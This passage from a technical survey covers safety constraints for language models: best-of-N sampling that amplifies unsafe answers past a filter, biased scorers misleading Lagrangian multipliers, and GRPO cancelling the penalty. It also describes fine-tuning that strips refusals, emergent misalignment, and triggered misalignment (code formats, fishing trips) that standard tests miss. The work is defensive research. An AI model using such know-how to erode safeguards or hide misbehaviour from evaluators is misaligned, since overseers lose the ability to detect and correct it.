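High average accuracy does not prevent this. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible answers, where the unsafe one has probability ε and a slightly higher learned reward. As ε shrinks, the average errors of both the safety scorer and the reward model approach zero. Yet drawing about 4.6/ε samples still returns the unsafe answer with 99% probability.

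An unsafe answer rarely outscores every possible safe one, so whether the pipeline returns an unsafe answer generally depends on which group produces very high scores more often. In a simulation, 39% of the candidates were safe, 1% were unsafe but admitted, and the filter rejected the rest. The unsafe candidates had a lower true reward, but the reward model's errors on them were five times as large. The pipeline returned an unsafe candidate 2.3% of the time with one sample and 99.96% of the time with 8,192. When the errors were equally large for both groups, the rate fell to zero by 32 samples. Drawing more samples can therefore make the pipeline safer or more dangerous, depending on the reward model's errors.

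### Safety hacking in a language model

For the main experiment, Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 harmful prompts. The filter was Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, and the reward model was Beaver, the helpfulness scorer from the Safe RLHF project. They treated labels from a classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, as the ground truth.

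The table shows how often the pipeline returned an unsafe answer. The last two columns split the rate for 256 samples into cases where no safe answer passed the filter and cases where an unsafe answer outscored the safe ones.

| Filter and reward model | 1 sample | 256 samples | No safe answer admitted | Unsafe answer outscored safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
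| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With one sample, the reward model has nothing to rank, so the first column measures only contamination. The increase with Beaver comes entirely from its ranking. Replacing Beaver with Skywork, another reward model, turned the increase into a decrease, although the answers, the filter's decisions and the labels were the same. Beaver rates only helpfulness, which may be why it ranks detailed answers to dangerous requests higher.

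An increase from 9.1% to 13.4% is well short of the near-certainty in the simulation, and the increase with ShieldGemma is small compared with its margin of error. But the rates leave out cases where the filter rejected every answer. With ShieldGemma these fell from 14% to 1%, so the share of all prompts that received an unsafe answer probably rose by more than the table suggests. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so the "true" feasible set in this experiment is itself an estimate.

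### What a limit on deviation can do

One remedy is to limit how far selection may depart from a reference distribution, here a random choice among the admitted answers. Let κ be the unsafe share of that distribution, and let w be the factor by which selection raises or lowers the probability of each answer. The average of w² under the reference distribution, C, measures the deviation. It is 1 when selection ignores the reward and grows as selection concentrates on fewer answers. Wachi and colleagues prove that

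$$\big|P(\text{unsafe})-\kappa\big|\le\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}.$$

If 2.5% of the admitted answers are unsafe, a policy with C = 2 returns an unsafe answer at most 18% of the time, however many candidates it samples. Returning only unsafe answers would multiply their probability by 40, so C would have to be at least 40. Choosing the best of N admitted answers has no such cap, because its C is about N/2 and so grows with N.

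Their method, constrained pessimistic sampling, favours answers with a high reward but penalises a large C. It adapts an idea from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), which used the same kind of penalty to stop selection from exploiting an imperfect reward model as N grows. In the simulation, the method kept the unsafe rate between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. With a penalty 50 times weaker, the rate reached 15% at 8,192 samples.

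A limit on deviation cannot remove contamination. Even at C = 1, the policy returns an unsafe answer with probability κ, and only a better filter lowers κ. The limit also restrains selection when the reward model happens to rank safe answers higher, which can make unsafe answers more common. With Skywork, the cautious method returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the plain best of 256.

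### How a biased average misleads the multiplier

The filter in these experiments applies the scorer to individual answers. A Lagrangian method also compares the scorer's average with the limit, and a scorer can rank answers perfectly while getting the average wrong. Han works out what this does to the three states in which a multiplier can settle. Let h be the true rate of harmful answers, b the scorer's average error and ε the limit. The multiplier responds to h + b, so the limit on the true rate is in effect ε − b:

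- Between zero and the cap, the true rate is ε − b instead of ε.
- At zero, the true rate can be anything up to ε − b. With a limit of 10% and a scorer that understates harm by 15 percentage points, a true rate of 25% would count as compliant.
- At the cap, the true rate is ε − b or higher. If the scorer overstates harm by enough, no model can get down to ε − b, and the multiplier ends up here however safe the answers are.

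Han's multiplier on refusals kept climbing, although the chatbot rarely refused harmless requests, because the scorer overstated refusals by 16 points. Meeting the 10% limit would have required a true rate of −6%. The resulting pressure against refusing made the limit on harmful help harder to meet.

To test the three states, Han distorted the probabilities from a commercial scorer called Jev without changing their order, and used the distorted values only in the penalty and the multiplier update. When Han cubed the probabilities, turning 0.5 into 0.125, the multiplier on harm returned to zero in all three training runs. Harmful help on held-out prompts averaged 12.2%, compared with 7.5% for the undistorted scores and 11.0% with no limit. When Han instead raised the probabilities to the power 0.3, turning 0.5 into 0.81, both multipliers hit their cap of 10 in every run. Harm averaged 7.1%,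 but this low figure reflects the cap that Han happened to choose.

A related shift appears in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), which added a learned visual danger signal to the multiplier update when training a simulated racing car. When the average of such a signal is a linear function of the real cost, adding the signal is equivalent to changing the cost limit. Here the change was only about 0.001 cost units, and removing the signal made no significant difference to the final cost.

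Where the true cost is available, it can directly set the multiplier λ. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) trains teams of simulated agents inside a learned model of their surroundings but updates λ from the cost of real episodes. A uniform error in the scale of the predicted cost then has no effect. However, the policy still learns from the predicted cost. If the model predicts no cost for an unsafe action, the penalty for that action is zero, and λ can rise indefinitely without discouraging it.

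### How GRPO can cancel the multiplier

Han trained the chatbot with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer gets an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

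On a harmful prompt, Han's basic reward is 1 − p, where p is the scorer's probability that the answer gives harmful help. With the penalty λp, the reward becomes 1 − (1 + λ)p. A larger λ spreads the rewards further apart, but it increases s by the same factor:

$$A_i=-\frac{(1+\lambda)(p_i-\bar p)}{(1+\lambda)\,\mathrm{std}(p)}=-\frac{p_i-\bar p}{\mathrm{std}(p)}.$$

Four answers with harm probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 get advantages of about 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60 whether λ is 0 or 100. Raising the multiplier, however much, does not strengthen the push towards safety.

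The cancellation is exact only when one score supplies both the reward and the penalty. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that if the two come from different signals, standardising their sum distorts the multiplier instead. If the reward and the penalty have equal weights but the reward varies ten times as much within the group, the reward has ten times as much influence on the update. The common denominator also depends on every multiplier, so raising one changes the influence of all the other terms.

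Their method, Constrained GRPO, standardises the reward and each cost separately before weighting them. They acknowledge that this no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly, but a larger multiplier now reliably gives its constraint more influence. They tested it on a three-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path, and required 99% compliance with each of three driving rules. On difficult real scenes, the model stayed on the road 78.9% of the time before reinforcement learning, 88.7% after training with a single standardised sum, and 92.8% with separate standardisation. The car also made less progress along its route, and neither version reached 99%. A program checks these rules, so the fault in GRPO does not depend on a flawed scorer.

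In the same comparison on school mathematics problems, the reward favoured short answers and correctness was a constraint. For a seven-billion-parameter model, separate standardisation raised accuracy from 73.1% to 88.7%. *GDPO* (2026), which also standardises each reward separately but has no constraints, reached 76.8%. PPO with a multiplier, which doesn't standardise within groups, did about as well as Constrained GRPO here, at 89.1%.

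### Han's two repairs

Han trained the chatbot, a version of Qwen3-VL-2B, for 80 steps on 120 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Before training, the model had given both harmful and harmless answers to each harmful prompt in four attempts. This mix matters because GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose answers all score the same. A frozen four-billion-parameter model scored each answer by estimating the probability of harmful help or refusal from the request and the text of the answer.

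Han corrected the scorer's average by labelling answers from a training run and fitting an isotonic map, a step function that converts raw scores into observed rates without reversing their order. About 200 labels per question reduced the average error to around 0.01. The penalty and the multiplier update use the corrected scores. The basic reward keeps the raw scores because a step function gives many answers the same score, which would leave GRPO less to compare. In a test with Jev, using the map in the basic reward as well raised harmful help from 5.7% to 7.0%.

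The other repair kept the multiplier in the advantage, either with Constrained GRPO or by setting s to 1. A larger language model, which never supplied rewards, then judged the answers to 1,037 held-out adversarial prompts. The table gives the rate of harmful help, averaged over three training runs.

| Form of GRPO | No limit | Limit with raw scores | Limit with corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
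| Standard | 8.9% | – | 10.2% |
| No scaling (s = 1) | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Constrained GRPO | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

Neither repair was enough by itself. Keeping the multiplier but using raw scores reduced harm only from 8.9% to 7.6%. Correcting the scores in standard GRPO left it at 10.2%, although the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7. Both repairs together gave 4.8% and did better than standard GRPO in every run.

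The model with both repairs refused 4% of a set of harmless requests that look risky, so its improvement did not come from refusing everything. Instructing the model to decline harmful requests, without any training, reduced harm to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the same set.

The trained model's absolute level of safety is less certain. A human annotator who checked 200 answers found that the judge had caught only about 72% of the harmful ones. Han also tried a stricter judge that was given the images. For one run without scaling, correcting the scores reduced harm from 12.7% to 7.1% according to the original judge and from 20.8% to 12.6% according to the stricter one. The improvement was large under both judges, but the result was below 10% only under the original judge.

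### A procedure for checking a scorer

The labelled answers should come from the whole training run. Han's scorer overstated refusals by a similar amount throughout, but its error on harm changed, and early in training it understated harm by 24 points. A few hundred randomly chosen answers are a reasonable start. A separate batch of the admitted answers with the highest rewards is also worth labelling, because amplification makes errors there especially harmful. That batch is not representative, so it should be excluded from the estimate of the average.

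The random sample gives a simple correction:

$$\text{true rate}\approx\text{average score on all answers}-\text{average of (score − label) on labelled answers}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased and derives its margin of error. If a yes/no scorer flags 18% of a very large batch and overstates the rate by 16 points on 200 labelled answers, the estimate is 2%. If all the scorer's errors are false alarms, the margin is about 5 points either way, which is precise enough to check a limit of 10% but not one of 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes another correction, which uses the scorer's accuracy on truly positive and truly negative cases separately.

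Measuring the violation rate takes many more labels when violations are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that false alarms then dominate the error. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a scorer that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag about 1.1% of all answers, about eleven times the true rate. Measuring such a small false-alarm rate takes many labelled harmless answers.

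After the map is checked on held-out labels, the corrected scores replace the raw ones in the penalty and the multiplier update. The correction fixes the average but keeps the scorer's ranking, so an unsafe answer that scored the same as a safe one still does. Dealing with those answers requires a better scorer or a limit on deviation.

The final evaluation needs a judge that supplied neither the rewards nor the labels for the correction. Han used the same judge for labelling and evaluation, so its mistakes could have affected both. When Han fitted the map to labels from a different model, harm in the version without scaling was 6.6% instead of 6.1%, which suggests that the overlap had little effect. A small human audit is still worthwhile, because two language models may make the same mistakes.

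These checks have to be repeated as the policy changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested how well a judge distinguished right from wrong answers to biology questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The same judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Applying the correction estimated for one model to both could make the better model appear clearly worse. A judge's performance may change in a similar way between early and late versions of a policy.

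These repeated checks need more than fresh answers, because a policy that has learned to respect a limit produces few violations to learn from. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied a scorer that predicts whether a program for processing heart recordings stays within its time and memory limits. They measured how often the scorer ranks a compliant program above a violating one. In one of four settings, retraining it on recent outputs reduced this rate from 100% to about 77%, even though all the new labels were correct. Adding an equal number of outputs from before the policy's training, which included violations, kept the rate at 100% in every setting.

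## Fine-tuning a safe model on data that pull it towards unsafe behaviour

Han trained the chatbot's helpfulness and its limits in a single run. More often, a developer starts with a language model that is already safe and fine-tunes it on new data, which may come from somebody else. Some companies sell this as a service, in which a customer uploads examples and the provider trains and runs the model. The provider controls the loss, the gradients and the mix of data, and can use any of them to protect the safeguard. These controls don't protect against someone who has the weights and wants to remove the safeguard.

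Uploaded data can make a model less safe when they contain harmful requests with compliant answers, but also when they contain nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6% to 75%. The training was harsh enough that the model's score on the knowledge test MMLU also fell, from 69% to 55%.

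Emergent misalignment is a stranger failure, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models to write code with hidden security flaws. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that roughly a fifth of GPT-4o's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after this training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice among the bad answers.

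### Removing the harmful part of each gradient

The simplest defence is to mix safety examples, such as harmful requests with refusals, into the customer's data. Training then minimises a weighted sum,

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\rho\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

with a fixed coefficient ρ. As with other fixed penalties, a strong enough task gradient can outweigh the safety term. Suppose the task gradient is g = (3, −4), the safety gradient is s = (0, 2) and ρ is 1. The sum is (3, −2). Training moves against it, so the second parameter increases and the safety loss rises.

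Gradient projection first removes the part of g that opposes s:

$$g'=\begin{cases}g-\dfrac{g\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s & \text{if } g\cdot s<0,\\[6pt] g & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(g'+\rho s).$$

This is the formula that corrected the two-motor robot's action, applied to a gradient. In the example, g′ is (3, 0) and the total is (3, 2), so the safety loss falls while the task still improves slightly.

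*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule, called SafeGrad, with 1,000 customer examples and 100 safety examples. The customer's task was classifying the sentiment of film reviews. As the harmful share of the customer's data rose from 5% to 25%, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 3% to 38% with plain mixing but stayed at about 4% with SafeGrad. Accuracy on the sentiment task was about 94% with both methods.

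Projection may explain only part of SafeGrad's results, because SafeGrad also replaces the usual loss on safety examples with a KL penalty. The harmful examples, safety examples and test prompts all derive from BeaverTails, and a provider will rarely have safety data that match the threat so closely.

*NeuronGuard* uses a variant that randomly picks which of the two gradients to project, to avoid favouring either objective. This is a drawback when safety is a constraint, because the update can still raise the safety loss. In the example, projecting s instead of g gives (0.96, 0.72). Adding this to g gives (3.96, −3.28), which raises the safety loss again.

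A developer may want to protect several behaviours at once. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, compute a gradient for each one and build a matrix U whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning these gradients. The rule is then

$$g'=g-U(U^\top g).$$

They aim to stop safety training from damaging general abilities, which is the reverse of SafeGrad's aim, but the formula works in either direction. They recompute U every few steps because the gradients change as the model does. They offer only a first-order argument that a small step leaves the protected losses unchanged, apart from terms in the square of the step's length.

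### Projecting the finished update

A provider can also leave training alone and correct the result. Safe LoRA, introduced by Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, does this for LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and learns a correction ΔW = ABᵀ, where A and B are narrow matrices with few parameters. Safe LoRA needs no safety data, only the weights of a safe chat model and of the base model it came from. For each layer it computes

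$$V=W_{\text{safe}}-W_{\text{base}},\qquad C=\frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F},$$

where ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. It then replaces ΔW with CΔW in every layer where the cosine between the two is below a threshold. The idea is that V contains what safety training changed, so an update that points elsewhere is suspect.

Safe LoRA uses C as a faster substitute for the exact projection, Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, but the two can give very different results. If V is square and invertible, Ĉ is the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged. C also rescales the update. For example, if V has only one direction and a norm of 0.1, C keeps only a tenth of ΔW's component in that direction. Some of Safe LoRA's benefit could therefore come from undoing part of the fine-tuning.

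The early results were good. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 purely harmful examples and scored its answers from 1 (safest) to 5. The score was 1.06 with C and 1.18 with the exact projection. Correcting about 11% of the layers was enough for this model, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed up to 35%.

Safe LoRA keeps the part of an update that lies along the supposed safety directions, whereas gradient projection removes the part that opposes the safety gradient. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested both keeping and removing such directions on five Llama and Qwen models. They took the k strongest directions of V as the columns of a matrix U_k and split each finished update into two parts:

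$$\Delta W_{\text{along}}=U_kU_k^\top\,\Delta W,\qquad \Delta W_{\text{across}}=(I-U_kU_k^\top)\,\Delta W.$$

One experiment trained a model on mathematics problems with 20% harmful examples mixed in, then kept only the part of the weight update orthogonal to the supposed safety directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy on school mathematics. Removing these directions lowered accuracy more than removing random directions, which served as a control, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

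Keeping only the part along these directions did not separate the two either. Compared with keeping random directions, it preserved more of the new skill after mathematics training, but also more of the harm after training on harmful answers. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect on behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the analysis with weights from separate safety training, and layer by layer, but found no direction specific to safety.

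This is good evidence against any method that relies on fixed directions taken from weight differences, including Safe LoRA. It is weaker evidence against SafeGrad, because SafeGrad recomputes the safety gradient for the current model at every step.

### The curvature argument

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues make a more general objection: curvature in the task loss can bend training into the safety directions even when it starts at right angles to them. Two parameters are enough to see how. Let the task loss be −x − kxy and the safety loss ½λy², and start from x = y = 0. The task gradient is (−1 − ky, −kx), which at the start is (−1, 0). It has no y component, so a check at this point would find no threat to safety. But training increases x, and once x is positive the gradient pushes y up as well. In continuous time,

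$$\dot x=1+ky,\quad \dot y=kx\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x\approx t,\quad y\approx\frac{kt^2}{2},\quad \frac{\lambda y^2}{2}\approx\frac{\lambda k^2t^4}{8}.$$

With k = 0.1 and λ = 100, the safety loss is 0.008 at t = 0.5, 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2. Each doubling of the training time roughly doubles progress on the task but multiplies the safety loss by 16, so a developer who checks early would find almost nothing wrong.

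The theorem of Springer and colleagues covers any number of parameters under three conditions:

- The safety loss curves sharply in only a few directions.
- The initial task gradient has a component of at most ε in those directions.
- The curvature of the task loss turns the gradient towards them with a strength of at least γ.

The movement in the sensitive directions, weighted by their sharpness, is then at least γt²/2 − εt, apart from terms in t³. In the example, γ = k√λ = 1 and ε = 0. The result holds for some initial period, but the theorem doesn't give the length of that period.

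The theorem also assumes that training follows the plain task gradient. If the developer removes the y component at every step, y stays at zero in the example, however strong the curvature. SafeGrad does nearly as well. It has nothing to project at y = 0, where the safety gradient is zero, but once y rises slightly, the gradients conflict and SafeGrad removes the part of the task gradient that increases y. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that projections which keep following the safety directions are a separate case, but they still list null-space projection and gradient filtering among the defences that fail according to their theory.

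Repeated projection can still fail if the safety directions turn during training. Suppose the safety loss is ½λ(y − cx²)² with c = 0.05, so that the safe points lie on a curve. At the start, the sensitive direction is still y. If the developer keeps removing the y component, y stays at zero while x grows, and the safety loss is 0.125t⁴, the same as with no projection in the first example. Recomputing the direction at every step largely solves this. With steps of length 0.01, y is only about 0.001 away from the curve at t = 2, compared with 0.2 for the fixed direction.

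The other possibility is that the developer has the wrong direction. If the estimate in the original example is off by 6 degrees, every increase in x also moves y a little, and the safety loss grows as roughly 0.5t². At t = 0.5 the loss is about 0.13, compared with 0.008 from curvature alone. A wrong direction looks like a more serious problem in practice than curvature, given the results of Ponkshe and colleagues and the fact that methods like SafeGrad estimate the safety gradient from small batches.

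Springer and colleagues did not train any model with projection, so their experiments do not settle the question. They did confirm that the safety loss is sharp in only a few directions. When they trained all weights, updates that overlapped more with those directions usually did more harm, but with LoRA this relationship was unclear.

### Choosing harmless data that don't conflict

Screening out training examples that conflict with safety has a moderate benefit but doesn't prevent the damage, which suggests that conflicting gradients are not the whole cause. Guo and colleagues used two published ranking methods to pick high-conflict and low-conflict sets of 100 harmless examples, and compared them with random sets. They report that all three kinds of set broke safety to a comparable degree. By their own figures, however, the models answered 53–71% of harmful requests after training on low-conflict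 examples, compared with 63–83% after training on random ones. The low-conflict set did worse in one of the six comparisons.

Screening is therefore a poor safeguard by itself. But the result isn't evidence against projection during training, because the ranking methods measure conflict before fine-tuning starts. The two-parameter example also has no conflict at that point.

Guo and colleagues suggest that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts the last stage, which turns that recognition into a refusal. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers to zero, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. *Safety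 at One Shot* (2026) restores refusals with a single example. The paper attributes this to different safety examples pushing the weights in almost the same direction.

Using LoRA instead of training all the weights also helped, but the models still answered more harmful requests as the number of training examples grew. The Llama model answered 2% of harmful requests after LoRA training on 100 harmless examples and 45% after 5,000. The corresponding rates for a Qwen model were 5% and 9%. For emergent misalignment, LoRA can have the opposite effect. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning.

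### Penalising distance from the safe model

Projection needs a safety direction. A KL penalty needs only the safe model itself and some prompts:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here θ₀ is the safe model, D is a set of prompts and μ is a fixed weight. The KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities for each possible continuation and is zero when they are equal. If the safe model refuses a request with probability 0.99, the divergence is 0.07 when the new model refuses with probability 0.9, and 0.64 when it refuses with probability 0.5.

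For small parameter changes, the divergence grows roughly quadratically, much like the safety loss ½λy² in the curvature example. Adding that loss as a penalty with μ = 1 leaves y at about kx/λ, which is 0.002 at t = 2, compared with 0.2 without a penalty. Perfect projection would hold y at exactly zero, which the penalty doesn't do. But the penalty doesn't require the developer to identify any direction, and it adapts when the sensitive directions turn, because training recomputes it for the current model.

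The penalty's effect depends heavily on which prompts it is applied to. SafeGrad applies it to safety prompts, where the developer wants to keep the old behaviour. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the customer's own data, where it works against the change the customer wants.

A stricter variant holds the model's internal representations in place:

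$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert h_\ell(x;\theta)-h_\ell(x;\theta_0)\big\rVert^2,$$

where h_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ. This also penalises internal changes that leave the answer unaffected. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, narrow the penalty to directions U_ℓ in which harmful and harmless prompts differ, and weight each one by an estimate F_ℓ of its importance:

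$$\big\lVert F_\ell\odot U_\ell^\top\big(h_\ell(x;\theta)-h_\ell(x;\theta_0)\big)\big\rVert^2.$$

They tested it on guard models, which screen the requests sent to other models. Fine-tuning on 2,000 harmless instructions reduced the refusal rate of one of them, Granite Guardian, from 85% to zero without the penalty and to 75% with it. However, they used only 20 harmful prompts, so 75% is 15 refusals, and they identified refusals by keywords.

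### Seven defences on the same data

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compare these methods most directly in *Selective Generalization*. They wanted a model to learn from flawed data without picking up broader bad behaviour, and gave each method the same limited set of safety examples. They tested mixing (with or without extra weight on the safety examples), a KL penalty on the safety examples, a penalty on internal representations, gradient projection, Safe LoRA, DPO and O-LoRA. O-LoRA, which is meant to keep new learning perpendicular to old learning, did so poorly that they left it out of their graphs.

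In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. The goal was a model that gives bad advice on medical questions but behaves well everywhere else. This goal is artificial, but it tests whether a method can stop a behaviour from spreading without blocking learning. The safety data were about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of general behaviour and performance on the medical task. DPO had more information, since it trained on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods. Plain mixing of safety examples did not help and made general behaviour slightly worse. Giving those examples more weight improved general behaviour but reduced performance on the medical task.

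Azarbal and colleagues attribute the failure of mixing to overfitting, in which the model learns to reproduce the 300 answers without keeping the disposition behind them. This may also be why the KL penalty did better with the same examples. The ordinary loss keeps rewarding higher probabilities for the exact words of each sample answer, whereas the KL penalty is zero when the model's output probabilities match those it had before fine-tuning.

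They reproduced the overfitting in a toy task in which a small model assigns colours to points according to a trigger word. The words came from seven categories, including foods, animals and positive emotions. Reversing the colours for positive emotions alone reduced accuracy on all the other categories to zero. Adding training examples with a single word from one of those categories usually corrected the answers for that word and little else. With five words, the model also recovered on other words in the category and often on other categories. Negative emotions, the category closest in meaning to the changed one, were hardest to recover.

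The other main experiment was on sycophancy. Gemma-2-2B learned to find greatest common divisors from data in which users sometimes proposed an answer. These answers were always correct, so the responses always confirmed them, and the model began to confirm wrong answers too. In the safety data, an assistant corrected false claims about capital cities.

Here gradient projection reached the best combination of mathematical skill and honesty. The KL penalty and the representation penalty also looked promising, and Safe LoRA again did poorly. The ranking is tentative, because the error bars were wide even with six training runs per method. Azarbal and colleagues suspect that Safe LoRA failed because the difference between a chat model and its base model includes training that encourages sycophancy. If so, keeping updates along that difference would preserve sycophancy.

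### Defences against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues ran a larger comparison that did not include projection methods. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly bad answers, about code, law, medicine and security. They tested the KL and representation penalties, mixing, and two methods that deliberately introduce bad behaviour during training.

Preventive steering adds a direction e, associated with evil answers, to the activations at one layer:

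$$\tilde h=h+\alpha e.$$

During training, the developer adds a vector e to the model's activations. This vector points along the average difference between the activations when the model follows an instruction to be evil and when it follows an instruction to be helpful. With e present, the model can fit the bad data without shifting its weights in that direction. The developer removes e after training. Inoculation prompting does something similar with instructions that describe the model as an evil assistant during training. The bad answers then reflect the instructions and need not change the model's usual character.

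They also developed a better way to choose the safety examples for mixing. Each candidate answer d gets the score

$$s_d=\frac{L_{\text{mis}}(d)-L_{\text{safe}}(d)}{L_{\text{safe}}(d)+\varepsilon},$$

where L_safe is the safe model's loss on the answer, L_mis is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant. A high score marks an answer that comes naturally to the safe model but not to the misaligned ones. They discard refusals, which made the model's other answers less coherent, and add the best of the rest, equal to 5% of the customer's data.

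The table shows averages over the four datasets. A misaligned answer in the trained subject counts as successful learning, because the model is trained to give such answers there.

| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned in the trained subject | Incoherent on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty on training data | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
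| Representation penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Mixing, random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Mixing, selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

Mixing in selected examples nearly eliminated the general misalignment without hindering the trained behaviour. Preventive steering and the KL penalty also reduced general misalignment, but the model learned much less of what the data taught. The representation penalty had no effect. The figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

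A KL penalty on the customer's data can stop a model from learning harmless tasks. In an artificial algebra task where symbols such as + and × exchange meanings, accuracy reached 30–38% with ordinary fine-tuning but only 0–1% with the penalty. The task requires answers that the original model considers very unlikely, and the penalty discourages such answers. On questions in Faroese, a more realistic task, the penalty did no harm. Preventive steering had a different weakness, which appeared when a smaller model learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a defence but did not improve with steering.

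Random mixing did far better here than in Azarbal and colleagues' medical experiment, although both used about 270 safety examples. The variety of the examples may explain the difference. Kaczér and colleagues drew theirs from a collection covering many subjects, and Azarbal and colleagues also got better results when they switched to a more diverse safety set. But the studies also used different models and different bad data, so this is only a plausible guess.

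### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning applies projection to activations. The developer identifies directions that seem to represent an unwanted concept and removes them throughout training. For a single direction v of length 1, the rule is

$$\tilde h=h-(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

Because the activation along v is ablated during training, increasing it does not lower the loss. After training, the model runs without the ablation. Drake and Eberstadt report that Casademunt and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and about sixfold in a Mistral model.

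Drake and Eberstadt found a case where a related method increased misalignment. When they trained a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from a direction associated with a misaligned character, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. The increase occurred in three separate runs, and steering along random directions did not cause it. They conclude that suppressing the direction works when the misaligned character is a shortcut for learning a covert task, such as writing insecure code, but can be counterproductive when the data are openly harmful.

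A simpler explanation may be that the weights compensate for the steering. If adding an evil direction during training makes them move away from it, subtracting the direction should make them move towards it, and the excess would appear once the steering stops. In that case, the result is a reason to be wary of subtraction but not necessarily of ablation, which leaves the weights no way to compensate along v.

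### Stopping early and testing with the right cues

A provider may not need any of these methods if the model learns the task before it becomes misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that this is common. In training runs of 40 steps on insecure code, models had learned an average of 93% of the task before emergent misalignment appeared. Stopping training early enough would have avoided 71% of the cases of misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance. Most of the damage in the curvature example also comes late.

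Early stopping depends on noticing the misalignment, and the usual test questions may not reveal it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate rose to 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1.

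The trigger can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting model behaved well when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 9% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

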